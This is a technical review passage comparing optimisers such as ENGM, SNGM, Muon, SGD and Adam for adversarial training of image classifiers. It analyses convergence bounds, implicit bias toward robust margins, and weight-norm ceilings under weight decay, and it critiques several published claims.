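Dabouei and colleagues argue that SNGM suits noisy gradients because its convergence depends on σ, while that of momentum SGD depends on σ². But the momentum SGD bound limits the squared gradient norm and the SNGM bound limits the norm itself, so both grow in proportion to σ after taking a square root. The real advantage of SNGM's bound is that it holds at any learning rate. However, its noise term, 2σ/√B, does not shrink when the learning rate falls. With a variance of 185 and a batch size of 128, this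 term equals 2.4, so the bound cannot guarantee an average gradient norm below 2.4, however long training lasts.

### Limiting each image's gradient

With gᵢ as the gradient from image i, ENGM replaces the momentum update of SGD by

wᵢ = min(α/‖gᵢ‖, 1)
v ← βv + (1/B) Σ wᵢgᵢ

and then subtracts ηv from the weights as usual. Gradients shorter than α stay as they are, and longer ones shrink to length α. Dabouei and colleagues prove that this limits the variance to 4α², since two vectors of length at most α can be no more than 2α apart. For their chosen α of 5, that is 100. The variance of any set of vectors is also at most their mean squared length, which gives a tighter limit of α² = 25. They measured 185 at the same budget without the limit.

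Shortening the gradients in ENGM makes their average a biased estimate of the true gradient. The images that lose influence are usually the ones that the network classifies worst under attack. A very small α also acts like a very small learning rate, and in the experiments it lowered both clean and robust accuracy.

Exact ENGM needs a separate backward pass for each image, so one iteration took 5.06 seconds, against 0.60 for momentum SGD. Dabouei and colleagues sped it up by estimating each wᵢ from the image's gradient with respect to its pixels, which a single backward pass gives for the whole batch. This works because the length of an image's gradient with respect to the network's weights is roughly a linear function of the length of its pixel gradient. They then multiply each image's loss by its estimated wᵢ and run ordinary momentum SGD on the reweighted loss. The error in the estimated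 wᵢ stayed below 10%.

Of the two versions tested, A-ENGM refits the linear relation every 50 iterations and takes 0.83 seconds per iteration, while N-ENGM assumes that the two lengths are proportional, so it needs no fitting and takes 0.75 seconds. The printed formula for the approximate weights has a maximum where the exact one has a minimum. This is presumably a misprint, since a maximum would enlarge short gradients and leave long ones unchanged.

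### Results on ResNet-18

Dabouei and colleagues trained each network for 120 epochs on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and averaged three runs. The drop is how much accuracy under 20-step PGD fell from the best checkpoint to the last, as a percentage of the best checkpoint's accuracy.

| Method | Clean | AutoAttack | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum SGD | 84.70 | 46.77 | 13.2% |
| Batch clipping | 83.98 | 47.59 | 10.1% |
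| SNGM | 83.73 | 47.75 | 9.9% |
| N-ENGM | 84.36 | 48.06 | 6.5% |
| A-ENGM | 83.61 | 48.46 | 5.1% |
| ENGM | 83.44 | 49.24 | 3.9% |

Rules that limit the whole batch gradient improve robust accuracy by about one point over momentum SGD, and exact ENGM improves it by 2.5 points. N-ENGM keeps about half of exact ENGM's gain and takes 25% more time per iteration. The table lists a 3.9% drop in accuracy for exact ENGM, but the accuracies printed beside it, 53.04% and 52.76%, imply a relative drop of only 0.5%. Either figure would be the smallest drop in the table.

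Batch clipping helped even though its threshold of 25 was well above the length of a typical batch gradient. A batch gradient is never longer than the average length of the gradients in it, which was about 10 at this budget, so clipping can only have affected unusual batches or stretches of training.

Results for a variant called F-ENGM suggest that limiting variance may not fully explain ENGM's benefit. F-ENGM rescales every image's gradient to the same length, enlarging short gradients as well as shrinking long ones. This limits the variance as ENGM does, yet the network scored 46.54% under AutoAttack, slightly below momentum SGD, and lost 12.0% from best to last checkpoint. The printed formula sets the common length to 1, while the text gives it as α, so smaller steps may account for part of the result. Still, ENGM's benefit seems to depend on shrinking long gradients without amplifying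 the gradients of images that the network already handles well.

Dabouei and colleagues also combined ENGM with four versions of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and Tiny-ImageNet (a reduced ImageNet). Robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose by an average of 2.15 points for ℓ∞ training and 1.16 for ℓ2 training, where the perturbations are smaller in Euclidean length. ENGM can reduce clean accuracy, however. On Tiny-ImageNet with standard adversarial training, it raised robust accuracy from 6.92% to 8.54% but lowered clean accuracy from 35.71% to 29.78%.

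### Later tests

Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, fine-tuned pretrained networks on CIFAR-10 using momentum SGD and batch clipping at length 1. Some transformers needed clipping to train at all. ViT-B reached 48.33% under AutoAttack with clipping, but without it the gradient exploded at the very start of training and the network ended at 10.00%, the level of random guessing. DeiT-S, a smaller vision transformer, failed in the same way. Swin-B, which restricts attention to local windows, lost only 0.38 points without clipping. On convolutional networks, clipping made almost no difference, whereas Dabouei and colleagues found an effect of 0.8 points on ResNet-18.

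Evidence for limiting each image's gradient also comes from ordinary training. *Robust and Fast Training via Per-Sample Clipping* (Nobile and Grohs, 2026) trained AlexNet, an older convolutional network, on CIFAR-100. Clipping each image's gradient beat both momentum SGD and batch clipping, even after counting the extra computing time. "Robust" in the title refers to rare, extremely large gradients, not adversarial attacks.

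Yan and colleagues cite the 2022 study as evidence that SGD gives more robustness than adaptive optimisers when gradients are noisy. That study argues nearly the opposite about momentum SGD, and the comparison in the table above includes no adaptive optimiser. Yan and colleagues did not test clipping, SNGM or ENGM against Muon.

### What a Muon step guarantees

Muon limits the update at a later stage than any of these rules. It lets noise into the momentum M and then sets the singular values of M to about 1. The descent guarantee of Yan and colleagues comes from an inequality for the loss after one such step. Let F be the adversarial loss as a function of one weight matrix W, G its true gradient, and r the rank of M, which is the number of its nonzero singular values. The loss after the step is at most

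F(W) − η‖M‖\* + η(1+e)‖G − M‖\* + η√r·‖M‖₂·d + ½Cη²r(1+e)²

where ‖·‖\* is the nuclear norm and ‖·‖₂ the spectral norm. Each of the four terms after F(W) has a separate source:

- −η‖M‖\* is the fall in loss if M were the true gradient and the orthogonalisation exact.
- η(1+e)‖G − M‖\* is the cost of the mismatch between the momentum and the true gradient. The number e is the amount by which the update's spectral norm exceeds 1.
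- η√r·‖M‖₂·d is the cost of stopping Newton–Schulz early, with d the Frobenius distance between Muon's actual direction and the exact one. In the earlier example with singular values 3 and 0.3, five rounds leave d = 0.34. This term is then 1.46η, against a promised fall of 3.3η.
- ½Cη²r(1+e)² is the cost of curvature. It does not shrink with the gradient.

The first two terms need to be read together because the mismatch can cancel most of the fall. With momentum kept as a sum, a constant gradient G leads to M = 10G. The fall is then 10η‖G‖\*, but the mismatch reduces it by 9η‖G‖\*, leaving η‖G‖\*. In general, with e = 0, the triangle inequality keeps the net fall from these two terms between −η‖G‖\* and η‖G‖\*, so the nuclear norm of the true gradient limits the fall that the step can guarantee. If the momentum points the wrong way, the guaranteed fall is negative.

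Noise inflates both terms. A 512 × 512 matrix of independent random numbers has a nuclear norm about 19 times its Frobenius norm because it spreads over hundreds of directions, whereas the two norms are equal for a gradient confined to a single direction. If noise has a tenth of such a gradient's Frobenius norm, its nuclear norm is 1.9 times the gradient's, so it can nearly triple the momentum's nuclear norm with no extra progress. A large ‖M‖\* is therefore weak evidence that a step will help much.

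### A fixed step size leaves the direction noisy

The mismatch term reflects a weakness of normalisation in general. *Momentum Improves Normalized SGD* (Cutkosky and Mehta, 2020) illustrates it with a single weight. If nine batches in ten give a gradient of 0.1 and the tenth gives −0.9, the average is zero, so the weight should not drift. Normalisation turns these gradients into +1 nine times and −1 once, which average 0.8, so the weight drifts steadily. Exact Muon without momentum normalises the gradient of a single weight in the same way.

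The remedy is to average gradients before normalising them. Cutkosky and Mehta prove that normalised SGD converges as fast as ordinary SGD, without needing huge batches, if momentum is applied before normalisation. Muon uses this order. *Denoise First, Orthogonalize Later* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared it with the reverse order while training two language models and found that orthogonalising first gave a higher validation loss. Orthogonalising a raw gradient gives signal and noise directions the same strength, and later averaging cannot restore the difference. The paper's theory assumes that the useful directions persist from step to step while the noise does not. The paper did not test this under adversarial training, where the attack recomputes the images as the network changes.

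Averaging gradients reduces their noise but does not remove it. For independent noise and β = 0.9, a running average reduces the norm of the noise to about 23% of its original value. The convergence bound in *On the Convergence Analysis of Muon* (2025) has a noise term of 2σ√(r(1−β)/((1+β)B)). For a matrix of rank 512 and batches of 128, this term is 4σ without momentum and 0.92σ at β = 0.9. Training for more steps does not lower this term. The stochastic bound in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* likewise leaves a term proportional to σ/√B.

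*Muon Under Gradient Noise and the Limits of Orthogonalization Near Optima* (Xie, 2026) examines the late phase of training, when noise outweighs the true gradient. If the noise is Gaussian, Muon's average update becomes proportional to the true gradient, as in SGD. But for large square matrices, each Muon step has about 39% more variance than an SGD step with the same average response to the gradient. By Xie's formula, momentum with β = 0.9 reduces this excess to at most about 13% over many steps. Xie proposes switching from Muon to SGD once noise dominates, but has not tested the switch in full training runs. Adversarial training would be a natural place to test it, because variance rises after the learning rate drops.

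### Do the loss curves support the inequality?

Yan and colleagues plot the training loss for all five networks and report that it falls faster and more smoothly with Muon than with SGD or AdamW. They attribute both effects to their inequality. The faster descent is compatible with the inequality, which bounds the loss after a Muon step but gives no prediction for SGD. The inequality also does not explain the smoothness, because its curvature term allows the loss to rise even when the gradient is small.

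The learning rate could also explain why SGD's robust accuracy on PreActResNet-18 oscillated much more than Muon's during the first 35 epochs. Yan and colleagues list an initial rate of 1.0 for convolutional networks, ten times the 0.1 that Dabouei and colleagues and Mo and colleagues used for SGD. The rate is first cut at about epoch 33, so an SGD learning rate that was too high would produce the same pattern.

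Yan and colleagues also trained PreActResNet-18 with a learning rate of 0.01 for every optimiser. SGD had the largest gradient norms, and Muon's loss fell fastest. However, the same learning rate does not give each optimiser the same step size. For a matrix with 512 singular values, an exact Muon update at this rate has a Frobenius norm of 0.01 × √512 = 0.23, whatever the gradient. SGD would need a momentum matrix with a Frobenius norm of 22.6 to move as far. The rate is also a tenth of SGD's usual 0.1, so SGD's steps may have been too small. Yan and colleagues caution that the test does not isolate the effect of the update's direction.

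Their explanation of this result also needs correcting. Muon's direction has the largest inner product with the momentum M among matrices of spectral norm at most 1, not, as they state, with the true gradient G among matrices with columns of length 1. The mismatch term measures the difference between G and M. A more direct test would tune each optimiser's learning rate separately and record both ‖G − M‖\* and the actual fall in loss during training, with G estimated from a very large batch and M rescaled to an average.

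## Which robust solution each optimiser favours

Optimisers can affect robustness through noise, but two optimisers can also reach different networks when their gradients are exact. A large network has many weight settings that fit the whole training set, even under attack, and these settings can behave differently on new images. They have nearly the same training loss, so the update rule helps determine which one training reaches. An optimiser's tendency to reach one kind of solution is called its implicit bias because the loss does not specify that preference.

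### Why the direction of the weights matters

The theory is clearest for a linear classifier trained with the exponential loss, which is e to the power of minus the margin. Once the classifier classifies every training point correctly, doubling all the weights doubles every margin and lowers the loss. The weights therefore grow without limit during training, and the loss approaches zero but never reaches it. Scaling all the weights equally changes no predictions, so only their direction matters.

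As the weights grow, the points with the smallest margins dominate the gradient. If two points have margins of 10 and 20, the first point's loss is about 22,000 times the second's. Training therefore keeps increasing the smallest margin relative to the size of the weights. The optimiser matters because the norm that measures that size depends on the update rule.

Tsilivis and colleagues prove a version of this for adversarial training. Suppose steepest descent in an ℓr norm minimises the worst-case loss. Then the following ratio tends to its largest possible value, γ:

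smallest worst-case margin on the training set / ‖w‖ᵣ

Equivalently, the weights converge in direction to the vector with the smallest ℓr norm among those that give every training point a worst-case margin of at least 1. The threat model affects this margin through the penalty ε‖w‖\*, and the optimiser determines which norm is minimised.

The proof has three steps:

1. The loss L is a sum of exponentials, so every worst-case margin is at least log(1/L).
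2. The dual norm of the gradient is always at least γL. While the weights travel a distance s, log(1/L) therefore rises by at least γs.
3. The distance travelled is at least the norm of the weights minus the norm they started with. As the weights grow, the starting point stops mattering, and the ratio of smallest margin to weight norm approaches γ.

The theorem assumes a linear model, an exact inner attack, the exponential loss, full-batch gradients, infinitely small steps and infinite training time. It also assumes that some linear classifier can classify every training point correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Cross-entropy behaves like the exponential loss in the limit, but adversarial training of a deep network on CIFAR-10 violates almost all the other conditions. It also normally uses weight decay, which stops the weights from growing without bound.

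### Three optimisers and one training point

For a single training point x = (2, 1) with label +1, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 and non-negative weights, the worst-case margin is 2w₁ + w₂ − 0.5(w₁ + w₂), or 1.5w₁ + 0.5w₂. Infinitely many weight vectors give a margin of at least 1, and each optimiser favours the one that is smallest in its own norm. Coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient entry at each step, is steepest descent in the ℓ1 norm.

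The last two columns give the worst-case margins on two new points that also have label +1.

| Optimiser | Norm | Favoured w | Margin at (1, −1) | Margin at (0.2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate descent | ℓ1 | (0.67, 0) | 0.33 | −0.20 |
| Gradient descent | ℓ2 | (0.6, 0.2) | 0 | 0.12 |
| Sign descent | ℓ∞ | (0.5, 0.5) | −0.5 | 0.60 |

All three solutions give the training point a worst-case margin of exactly 1, so they have the same training loss. At the point (1, −1), only coordinate descent's solution withstands the attack. Gradient descent's solution lets the attacker reach the decision boundary, and sign descent's fails. At (0.2, 2), sign descent's solution is the most robust and coordinate descent's is the least.

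Coordinate descent is the only one of the three optimisers whose norm, ℓ1, is the dual of the ℓ∞ attack norm. This gives it an advantage when the true rule depends on few inputs, but the advantage does not hold on every dataset.

### Sparse and dense data

Tsilivis and colleagues make this dependence precise with upper bounds on the robust test error. Let u be the true classifier, d the number of inputs and m the number of training points. Up to constants, and leaving out a term that both bounds share, the bounds under an ℓ∞ attack are:

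- for solutions with a small ℓ1 norm, (max‖x‖∞ · ‖u‖₁ · √(2 log 2d) + ε‖u‖₁)/√m
- for solutions with a small ℓ2 norm, (max‖x‖₂ · ‖u‖₂ + ε√d · ‖u‖₂)/√m

The attack adds the terms with ε. Suppose d = 512 and u has four entries equal to 1 and zeros elsewhere. The attack term is then 4ε for ℓ1 and about 45ε for ℓ2. If all 512 entries equal 1, both terms are 512ε. The price of the wrong norm is therefore high when the true classifier is sparse, meaning that it uses few inputs. Whether the inputs themselves are sparse matters too:

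| True classifier | Inputs | Without an attack | Under an ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | Dense | ℓ1 better | ℓ1 better |
| Sparse | Sparse | similar | ℓ1 better |
| Dense | Dense | similar | similar |
| Dense | Sparse | ℓ2 better | ℓ2 better |

These comparisons are between upper bounds, which can be loose. Tsilivis and colleagues checked them on synthetic data with 512 inputs by measuring the robust generalisation gap (robust accuracy on the training set minus robust accuracy on test data) for coordinate and gradient descent. When both the classifier and the inputs were dense, the two optimisers had similar gaps in ordinary training. In the same setting, adversarial training with few examples gave gradient descent a gap more than 20 points larger, although the bounds suggest a near tie. With a dense classifier and very sparse inputs, coordinate descent had no advantage, as the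 bounds predicted.

### The effect of the budget

In these simulations, coordinate descent's average advantage grew as the budget rose from zero to a quarter of the largest budget that any linear classifier could withstand on the training set. The advantage must eventually shrink, because every optimiser reaches the same solution at that largest budget.

A larger ε increases the penalty on ‖w‖₁ at test time, which hurts optimisers that spread their weight over many inputs. But adversarial training applies the same penalty to the training points. Tsilivis and colleagues show that the favoured solution also minimises ‖w‖ᵣ + λ‖w‖\* among the classifiers with an ordinary margin of at least 1 on every training point, where λ grows with ε. When ε is large, the threat model's norm, ‖w‖\*, therefore dominates the optimiser's norm, ‖w‖ᵣ.

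In the example, the largest possible budget is 2. With gradient descent, the second weight is half the first at ε = 0, a third at ε = 0.5 and zero at ε = 1. For any budget between 1 and 2, all three optimisers favour the same direction, (1, 0).

The optimiser that gives more robustness can also give lower clean accuracy. On dense data with a training budget of half the maximum, gradient descent generalised better than coordinate descent on clean inputs but was less robust.

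### Architecture can change the bias

An optimiser keeps a norm of the parameters small, so its bias depends on how the function is parameterised. A diagonal linear network can represent the same classifiers as an ordinary linear model, but each of its weights is a difference of two squares, w = a² − b². For a given w, the smallest possible value of a² + b² is |w|, reached when a or b is zero. Keeping the Euclidean norm of the parameters small therefore keeps the ℓ1 norm of w small, which gives gradient descent the bias of coordinate descent.

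The proof guarantees only that training reaches a point satisfying the first-order conditions for a minimum. In the example, w = (0, 2) also satisfies these conditions, although its ℓ1 norm is three times that of the best solution. In the simulations, however, gradient descent on diagonal networks generalised much like coordinate descent.

This complicates predictions for deep networks. Tsilivis and colleagues build on a 2022 theorem by Lyu and Zhu about networks in which scaling all the weights by a factor c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. The theorem shows that adversarial training with gradient descent tends towards weights with a small Euclidean norm, again only up to first-order conditions. How this affects the network as a function of its input pixels depends on the architecture.

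### Experiments on small networks

Tsilivis and colleagues then compared gradient descent with sign descent on handwritten digits from MNIST. They chose sign descent because it was easier to run on neural networks than the other steepest-descent methods.

The first network had one hidden layer of ReLU units and no biases, and was trained to separate 2s from 7s. Training used full-batch gradients and a ten-step PGD attack. Without an attack, gradient descent and sign descent generalised about equally well. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, both reached 100% robust accuracy on the training images, but sign descent's robust test accuracy was 4.11 percentage points higher, averaged over three random seeds. Robust test accuracy also fell late in training with gradient descent, but not with sign descent.

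The second network was convolutional, had biases and classified all ten digits. On this network, gradient descent generalised better than sign descent, and its lead grew with larger budgets and fewer training images. The learning rates were 0.1 for gradient descent and 0.0001 for sign descent, which diverged at the larger rates tested. The comparisons used each network at the first epoch when its training loss fell below a set threshold, so that neither optimiser gained an advantage by training for longer.

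Both experiments support the claim that the optimiser matters more under attack than without one, but they don't support a general ranking of optimisers. In linear theory, sign descent is the worst match for an ℓ∞ attack, yet it won on the first network and lost on the second. Tsilivis and colleagues do not derive either outcome from theory, and they call extending their result to other optimisers on such networks a leap of faith.

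### Robustness without adversarial training

In *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021) studied the same bias in ordinary training, the special case ε = 0. They prove that, for linear models on separable data, ordinary training reaches the maximally robust classifier if the optimiser matches the threat model. This classifier gets every training point right under the largest possible perturbation budget. Coordinate descent gives maximal robustness to ℓ∞ attacks, gradient descent to ℓ2 attacks and sign descent to ℓ1 attacks.

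The table illustrates the pattern by giving the largest budget that each optimiser's ordinary solution can withstand at the same training point, (2, 1).

| Optimiser | Solution | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate descent | (0.5, 0) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Gradient descent | (0.4, 0.2) | 1.67 | 2.24 | 2.50 |
| Sign descent | (0.33, 0.33) | 1.50 | 2.12 | 3.00 |

Each optimiser is best in one column. On synthetic data, the differences grew with the number of inputs per training point. The guarantee covers only the training points, so a classifier can be maximally robust on them and still do badly on new data.

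Faghri and colleagues also show that architecture affects the result. Gradient descent on a two-layer linear convolutional network gives maximal robustness to perturbations whose strength is limited at every frequency. But when Faghri and colleagues attacked leading robust CIFAR-10 networks with such perturbations, accuracy fell almost to zero at a budget of 20/255.

### SGD against Adam in ordinary training

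Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023), in *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, trained deep networks on seven image datasets with SGD, Adam and RMSProp, a relative of Adam without momentum. For each optimiser they tried a wide range of learning rates and kept the network with the best validation accuracy. Clean accuracy was similar across the three, but SGD gave clearly higher accuracy under Gaussian noise, ℓ2 attacks and ℓ∞ attacks. The linear theory in the table above also ranks gradient descent above sign descent for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. It ranks sign descent first for ℓ1 attacks, which Ma and colleagues did not test.

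The explanation concerns parts of an image that the classifier does not need. Any image is a sum of wave patterns of different frequencies, and natural images have little energy in the high ones. When Ma and colleagues removed more than half of these patterns from the training images, accuracy on the original test images hardly changed. They call the unneeded patterns irrelevant frequencies, and ordinary training places few limits on how a network responds to them.

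They then divided the frequencies into ten equal bands and added noise to one band of the test images at a time. Noise in the lowest band hurt all networks about equally. Noise in higher bands had little effect on SGD-trained networks, but on CIFAR-100 it badly hurt the networks trained with Adam and RMSProp, especially in the middle bands.

A linear model with three pixels shows how sign descent can cause this. Suppose the pattern (1, −2, 1) never occurs in the training images. The gradient is then always perpendicular to it, so gradient descent never changes the weight on that pattern. For example, the gradient (3, 1, −1) has a dot product of 3 − 2 − 1 = 0 with the pattern. The sign of the same gradient is (1, 1, −1), which has a dot product of 1 − 2 − 1 = −2, so sign descent does change the weight. The new weight has no effect on training images, but an attacker can exploit it by adding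 the pattern to a test image.

Ma and colleagues analyse this setting with squared loss and an ℓ2 budget of ε. For any model that fits the clean data perfectly, the adversarial loss is ε²‖w‖²/2, so unneeded weight reduces robustness. They also found that deep networks trained with SGD often had smaller Lipschitz constants.

This mechanism should be weaker in adversarial training, because the attack puts the missing patterns into the training images, which penalises the weight the model gives them. SGD's advantage over Adam in ordinary training is therefore weak evidence about which gives more robustness in adversarial training.

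### Muon, margins and corrupted images

For Muon, the closest evidence on deep networks also comes from ordinary training. Ruan and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and the small vision transformer ViT-S on ImageNet, tuning the learning rate for each optimiser. They measured accuracy on ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, at five strengths. The figures are percentages averaged over all corruptions and three training runs.

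| Network | AdamW | SGD | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 28.49 | 31.85 | 32.17 |
| ViT-S | 54.12 | 49.22 | 55.84 |

On ViT-S, Muon leads AdamW by 1.7 points and comes first in all four families of corruption. On ResNet-18 its lead over SGD is only 0.3 points, about the size of the variation between runs, and SGD does slightly better on blur and digital corruptions. Part of any gap may reflect higher accuracy on clean images.

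The ImageNet-C results do not show that Muon gives adversarial robustness. ImageNet-C applies the same changes to images whatever the network, whereas an adversarial attack searches for the change that does most damage to a particular network. A network can withstand random noise and still fail under an attack of the same size.

Ruan and colleagues link Muon's lead to larger margins. In a multi-class network, the margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. At the final layer of ViT-S, the average margin was 3.29 for Muon, 3.13 for AdamW and 2.74 for SGD. This margin is a difference between scores rather than a distance between images, so multiplying all the scores by a constant greater than 1 would raise it without making the network any harder to attack.

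They also prove a margin result for a one-layer model whose classes come in groups, like breeds of dog within the class of dogs. Each input has a feature of strength a for its group and a feature of strength b for its own class. The result depends on the ratio of how strongly the classifier separates groups to how strongly it separates classes within a group. With n classes per group, this ratio is √(a²n + b²)/b for Muon and 1 + an/b for Adam. With a = b and n = 10, the ratios are 3.3 and 11. At the same training loss, a lower ratio gives a larger average margin, because the classifier is relatively better at separating classes within a group, which are harder to tell apart.

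In this model, Muon's margin exceeds Adam's at every loss level and gradient descent's until the loss becomes extremely small. Theories of implicit bias describe the phase after that point. The model also assumes that the input features are exact, with no noise or attack.

### Which margin Muon maximises

Muon is steepest descent under the spectral norm, so one would expect it to favour solutions with a small spectral norm. *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis, 2025) proved this for linear classifiers when the orthogonalisation is exact. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) shows that practical Muon, with a fixed number of Newton–Schulz rounds and a small positive constant in the scaling step, instead ends at the solution with the smallest Frobenius norm, as gradient descent does.

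The original implementation divides the momentum by its Frobenius norm plus 10⁻⁷, to avoid dividing by zero, and this constant causes the change. It has no effect when the momentum is much larger than 10⁻⁷. But as the loss approaches zero, the momentum shrinks far below 10⁻⁷, and the scaled matrix becomes tiny as well. Five rounds of the fifth-degree polynomial then multiply every singular value by 3.4445⁵, or about 485. Since all singular values grow by the same factor, the update is proportional to the momentum, as in gradient descent.

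Adversarial training is unlikely to reach this regime, because Dabouei and colleagues found that its gradients stay large even late in training. The proof also covers only very small learning rates, below about 10⁻⁹ for logistic loss with inputs of length 1 and the constant set to 10⁻⁷. In simulations, however, Wu and colleagues saw the same drift towards the Frobenius solution at a learning rate of 0.05 over 500,000 updates, and it happened sooner with larger constants.

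Removing the constant does not restore the spectral solution, because a fixed number of rounds leaves the singular values unequal. Wu and colleagues use the training example diag(2, 1), a matrix with 2 and 1 on its diagonal. The Frobenius solution is diag(0.4, 0.2), whose entries have a ratio of 2, and the spectral solution is diag(1/3, 1/3), whose ratio is 1. The simpler iteration always ends between these two solutions. Five rounds of the fifth-degree polynomial overshoot the spectral solution and end with a ratio between 0.56 and 0.75.

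Yan and colleagues' algorithm, as written, uses the simpler iteration without a constant. On diag(2, 1), five rounds bring the ratio of the singular values almost exactly to 1. On a training example with the singular values of the earlier momentum matrix, 3 and 0.3, five rounds bring it to about 1.5, which is much closer to the spectral solution's 1 than to the Frobenius solution's 10. To guarantee the spectral solution, Wu and colleagues increase the number of rounds during training, reaching 35 by step 1,000.

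None of these results on Muon covers adversarial training. Fan and colleagues analyse linear models on clean data, as do Wu and colleagues, who leave nonlinear networks and mini-batch noise to future work. Tsilivis and colleagues prove a theorem that does cover attacks, but they state it only for ℓr norms of a weight vector. Its proof seems to use only properties that all norms share, so the theorem should extend to exact Muon on a linear model with a weight matrix.

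If it does extend, it would not favour Muon in every case. When the earlier training point is written as the matrix diag(2, 1) and the attacker can change every entry by up to 0.5, the smallest robust solution in spectral norm is diag(0.5, 0.5), which corresponds to sign descent's solution. On the new point diag(1, −1), the spectral solution has a worst-case margin of −0.5, while gradient descent's solution, diag(0.6, 0.2), has a margin of 0. On diag(0.2, 2), the spectral solution has the larger margin, 0.60 against 0.12.

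## From bounded updates to bounded weights and Lipschitz constants

If Muon keeps weight matrices small in spectral norm, the networks it trains might also respond less to small changes in an image. Yan and colleagues turn this idea into an argument with four steps:

1. Each Muon update has a spectral norm of at most about 1 times the learning rate.
2. With decoupled weight decay λ, the spectral norm of every weight matrix then stays below about 1/λ.
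3. The product of the layers' spectral norms is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant.
4. If the margin on an image exceeds that constant times the length of the largest allowed perturbation, no attack within the budget can succeed.

Each step is a valid inequality for a plain network of matrices and ReLU units. The problems are the size of the resulting bounds and the parts of real networks that the argument leaves out.

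### Deriving the ceiling on the weights

Let e again be the amount by which an update's spectral norm exceeds 1. A Muon step shrinks the weights by the factor 1 − ηλ and then adds an update of spectral norm at most η(1 + e). The norm of a sum is never larger than the sum of the norms, so

new ‖W‖₂ ≤ (1 − ηλ)‖W‖₂ + η(1 + e)

Write B for (1 + e)/λ. Subtracting B from both sides gives

new ‖W‖₂ − B ≤ (1 − ηλ)(‖W‖₂ − B)

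A norm that starts below B therefore stays below it. If a norm starts above B, the excess shrinks by at least a fraction ηλ at every step. At B, the decay removes as much as the largest possible update adds. The derivation requires only that ηλ lies between 0 and 1 and doesn't depend on the loss, so it holds for adversarial training as well as ordinary training.

Yan and colleagues use λ = 0.0005 and put the ceiling at about 2,200, which corresponds to e = 0.1. The simpler Newton–Schulz iteration in their algorithm cannot overshoot 1, so e is zero and the ceiling is 2,000.

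*Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) gives a geometric argument, credited to Sfyraki and Wang, for the same limit. As in Scion's constrained form, each step takes a weighted average of the old weights and another matrix, here −UVᵀ/λ, in the proportions 1 − ηλ and ηλ. That matrix has spectral norm exactly 1/λ, and an average of two matrices within the limit is also within it. Muon with weight decay is thus a form of the Frank–Wolfe method, an algorithm for minimising a function over a bounded set.

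The learning rate sets how quickly the weights can approach the ceiling. On CIFAR-10, an epoch takes 391 steps with batches of 128. Yan and colleagues list an initial rate of 1.0 for convolutional networks. At that rate, a matrix that starts near zero could reach a norm of about 355 after one epoch and almost 2,000 by the first rate cut. For vision transformers they list a rate of 0.001. A 100-epoch run then adds at most about 14.5 to the norm, so the norm never gets near the ceiling of 2,000.

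### How far below the ceiling the weights stay

Yan and colleagues trained PreActResNet-18, WideResNet-34-10 and ViT-B, each with SGD, AdamW and Muon, on a mix of ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks, and recorded the median and largest spectral norm over the layers after every epoch. In all nine runs the largest norm stayed between about 1 and 55. They describe this as three to four orders of magnitude below the ceiling, but the ceiling of 2,200 is only about 40 times the top of that range.

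Reaching the ceiling would require thousands of updates that all push in the same direction, but real updates partly cancel each other. By a rough calculation, if successive updates were independent random orthogonal matrices, the spectral norm of a large square weight matrix would settle near 2√(η/2λ), which is 63 at η = 1. Momentum makes successive updates resemble each other and so raises the estimate, but norms in the tens would not be surprising. In this picture, weight decay limits the weights by balancing the fluctuating updates, at a level far below 1/λ.

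This also bears on the claim that Muon with decoupled weight decay solves a constrained problem. Under certain conditions, *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* proves convergence to a point satisfying the first-order conditions for minimising the loss subject to ‖W‖₂ ≤ 1/λ. At such a point the following score is zero:

‖G‖\* + λ·(the inner product of W and G)

Here G is the gradient of the loss. When the constraint holds, the second term cannot fall below −‖G‖\*, so the score is zero in only two cases. Either the gradient vanishes, or W has a singular value of exactly 1/λ in every direction where the gradient does not vanish. The weight norms are under 55, far below 1/λ = 2,000, so only the first case is possible, and it is the usual condition for an unconstrained minimum. The constraint therefore did not determine the solution at this weight decay.

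The theorem also requires learning rates whose sum is infinite and whose squares have a finite sum. A schedule that cuts the learning rate twice and stops after 100 epochs does not meet that requirement. *Muon is a Nuclear Lion King* illustrates the constraint with plots for λ = 1 and λ = 2, which give upper bounds of 1 and 0.5. These decay coefficients are thousands of times larger than the one used in adversarial training.

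On every architecture, the norms under Muon and SGD levelled off by about epoch 35, just after the first learning-rate cut. Yan and colleagues interpret this as the plateau their theorem predicts, but it more likely reflects smaller steps than a balance between updates and weight decay. The theorem's ceiling on the norms does not depend on the learning rate, and at a rate of 0.1, weight decay needs about 50 epochs to shrink a matrix to 37% of its size.

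### AdamW has a ceiling too

*Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* proves the same bound for any update rule with decoupled weight decay whose updates, before multiplication by η, have size at most b in some norm. The weights end up with size at most b/λ in that norm. Yan and colleagues, however, present the ceiling as a property that distinguishes Muon from adaptive optimisers such as AdamW.

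Adam satisfies this condition, as a short derivation shows. For one weight, M and V are weighted sums of past gradients and of their squares, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits a sum of products by the sums of squares, gives

|M|/√V ≤ (1 − β₁)/√((1 − β₂)(1 − β₁²/β₂))

At β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999 the right-hand side is 7.27. The small constant c and the correction for starting the averages at zero can only lower the ratio. Whatever the gradients, Adam can't move a weight by more than 7.27η in one step, so with weight decay no weight can settle above 7.27/λ in absolute value.

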